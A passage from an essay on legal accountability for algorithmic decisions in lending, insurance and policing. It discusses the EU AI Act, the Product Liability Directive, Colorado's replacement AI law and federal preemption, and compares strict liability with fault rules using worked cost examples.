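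Bridges succeeded because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased. He did not have to prove that it was. The vendor had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but said it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. The rule is also useful for risk scores, because an outsider can more easily show that nobody ran a test than work out what the test would have found. But Bridges received only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, with no compensation. A force that tests its software can also meet the duty without using the fairest tool available.

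Trade secrets can also prevent defendants from challenging evidence. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American courts too often defer to software and deny defendants the source code behind the evidence used to convict them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the vendor would not disclose how it weighted the factors. A New Jersey appeals court took a better approach in *State v. Pickett* (2021), ordering confidential access to the code of a DNA-analysis program so that the defendant's expert could look for errors without exposing the code to the vendor's competitors.

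In 2026, Colorado legislators considered and shelved three bills to restrict police access to potentially identifying data, including one covering historical locations from number-plate readers, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. Italy now requires qualified staff to review AI output, and to document the review, before police rely on it in a decision affecting someone (Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

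### Vendors and users under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, document the system and assess whether it complies before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties, and a bank that buys a model can become its provider by substantially modifying it.

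An AI system is not high-risk merely because it is used in a listed sector, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. The table shows how the Act's list treats uses discussed in earlier sections.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit category excludes it |
| Pricing life or health insurance | Yes |
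| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Predicting whether a person will offend | Yes, unless the Act bans the system |
| Predicting where crime will occur | Generally no |
| Trading shares | No |

It makes sense to omit trading because MiFID II already regulates it. Leaving out car insurance is harder to defend, since European drivers have to buy it and insurers use similar personal data to price it.

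According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these duties start only on 2 December 2027 because technical standards and official guidelines are unfinished. Many systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, under a separate grace period whose scope the same amendment clarified (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems meant for public authorities, including the police, must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender or police force therefore has a reason to keep an old model it might otherwise have replaced.

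Breaches can lead to large fines, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation.

### Software as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software such as AI systems and cloud services. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

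A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The manufacturer can also no longer argue in its defence that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software or an update within its control, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

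These changes address much of Matthias's worry about machines that learn after they leave the factory. If his lift injured the executive, its maker could hardly avoid liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. The maker could still try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence the Directive largely keeps.

The Directive does not compensate for purely financial loss, so it would not help the executive in Matthias's example, who missed a meeting. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. According to its preamble, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create a claim by themselves. A wrongly refused borrower or an overcharged driver therefore gets nothing under it. Nor would the Directive change JPMorgan's practice,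 described in ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), of leaving customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

The Directive may help a patient who is injured after software leads an insurer to end her care too early. She would sue the software's maker and would still have to show that the tool was unsafe and that the defect, not a clinician's independent judgement, caused her injury. An insurer that only used the tool would generally not be liable under the Directive.

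The old and new rules will operate side by side for about ten years, and countries have made uneven progress in adopting the new ones (Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed extending strict product liability to software, but does not expect to finish its report until late 2027.

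A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people claim for some of the harms that the first leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but a court could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. These rules could have helped someone refused a loan in a country where national law allows claims for financial loss or discrimination.

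Italy has since adopted similar tools. A decree in force since September 2026 provides for disclosure, a rebuttable presumption of causation and direct claims against liability insurers. Recent incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for European legislation (Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*), but members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the rules (Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

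### Colorado's new law and the federal challenge

In 2024, Colorado passed the first general American state law on AI, then replaced it before it took effect. The original law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required deployers to assess their systems every year. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops both requirements.

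From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a company to tell customers if it uses software that materially influences an important decision, such as whether to lend. If the decision goes against a customer, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role. The customer can then ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not default to the software's output. These requirements come close to the conditions for a real human decision, but the words "commercially reasonable" could greatly weaken them for small loans.

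Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Customers can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the court must divide the fault between vendor and institution. Suppose a borrower wins $100,000, and the court finds a bankrupt vendor 70% at fault and the lender 30%. If the lender owes only its own share, she receives $30,000. Under joint and several liability, which Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists as a feature of the original law, she could collect the full $100,000 from the lender. The new law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to the other party, though the company may insure against that cost.

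Little of this applies to insurance or policing. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on data and algorithms count as complying with the Act, and most of the Act does not apply to organisations covered by federal health-privacy law, which include health insurers. Fraud prevention is exempt. The state's lawyers also think the Act does not apply to state and local governments (Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026)).

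A lawsuit may delay enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's original law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. A court order that also covers the replacement law bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. xAI does not have to file the request until after Colorado adopts its final rules.

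The lawsuit is part of a wider federal effort to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the agency has no such power. No court has yet accepted the FTC's theory.

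The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would not affect most of the decisions discussed here. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, vastly more than a credit model needs, and preserves state rules for deployers. One of the bill's sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive as well (Broadband Breakfast (2026), *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Matt Schruers, president of the trade group CCIA, argues that differing state rules burden smaller companies most (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but the states may still move faster than Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

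### Strict liability or fault

The law could make an institution pay for every wrong decision its software makes, or only for those it could have prevented with reasonable care. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly ends cover for 100 patients a year, costing each $10,000. A second review would cost the insurer $300,000 a year and prevent half the errors, saving patients $500,000. The table gives the insurer's yearly cost, assuming that courts consider it careless to skip the review.

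| Rule | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all patients claim | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Fault, all claim and can prove it | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Strict liability, 80% claim | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Fault, 80% claim but only a quarter of them can prove it | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Strict liability, 20% claim | $200,000 | $400,000 |

When every patient claims and can prove her case, both strict liability and a fault rule make the review worthwhile for the insurer. Under a fault rule, however, the patients bear the $500,000 of harm that remains. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that who bears such harm also affects how much of an activity people undertake. If the model saves the insurer $700,000 a year, the insurer will abandon it under strict liability, because the review and the remaining harm together cost $800,000. Under a fault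 rule, the insurer will keep the model because it pays only for the review.

Strict liability has a clear advantage when carelessness is hard to prove, as it often is when the institution holds all the records. But it fails if too few people claim, as the last row shows. Patients who do not know a model was involved, or are too ill to complain, do not claim under either rule. Notifying patients and giving them access to evidence are therefore as important as the choice between the two rules.

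Defenders of fault-based rules object that strict liability could discourage better technology. This is a good objection if strict liability applies only to software. Suppose an insurer's staff would make 150 wrong decisions a year and its model 100, and the insurer pays $10,000 for each error it is liable for. If courts found carelessness in 30 of the staff's errors, the insurer would pay $300,000 for those but $1 million for the model's, so it would keep the less accurate staff. The objection does not apply if the insurer is strictly liable for wrongful refusals however it makes them, because the staff's errors would then cost it $1.5 million.

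Deciding what counts as an error is harder. No court can tell which refused applicants would have repaid, so making a lender compensate them all would punish it for failing to predict perfectly. Strict liability suits errors that someone can identify afterwards, such as another person's debt in an applicant's file, a refusal that broke the terms of the policy or a program that kept trading after it had filled the order. A duty to test the model and meet a reasonable standard makes more sense for the accuracy of its predictions.

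Compensation without fault could also be useful in policing. If a force had to pay $200 to every person it searched because of a score and found carrying nothing illegal, 10,000 such searches would cost it $2 million. False alarms would then appear as a cost in the force's accounts, much as they do in the lender's. But taxpayers would bear that cost, including people in the neighbourhoods that police search most, and officers would have a reason to leave the score out of their reports. The payments would work only if an outsider could check what prompted each search.
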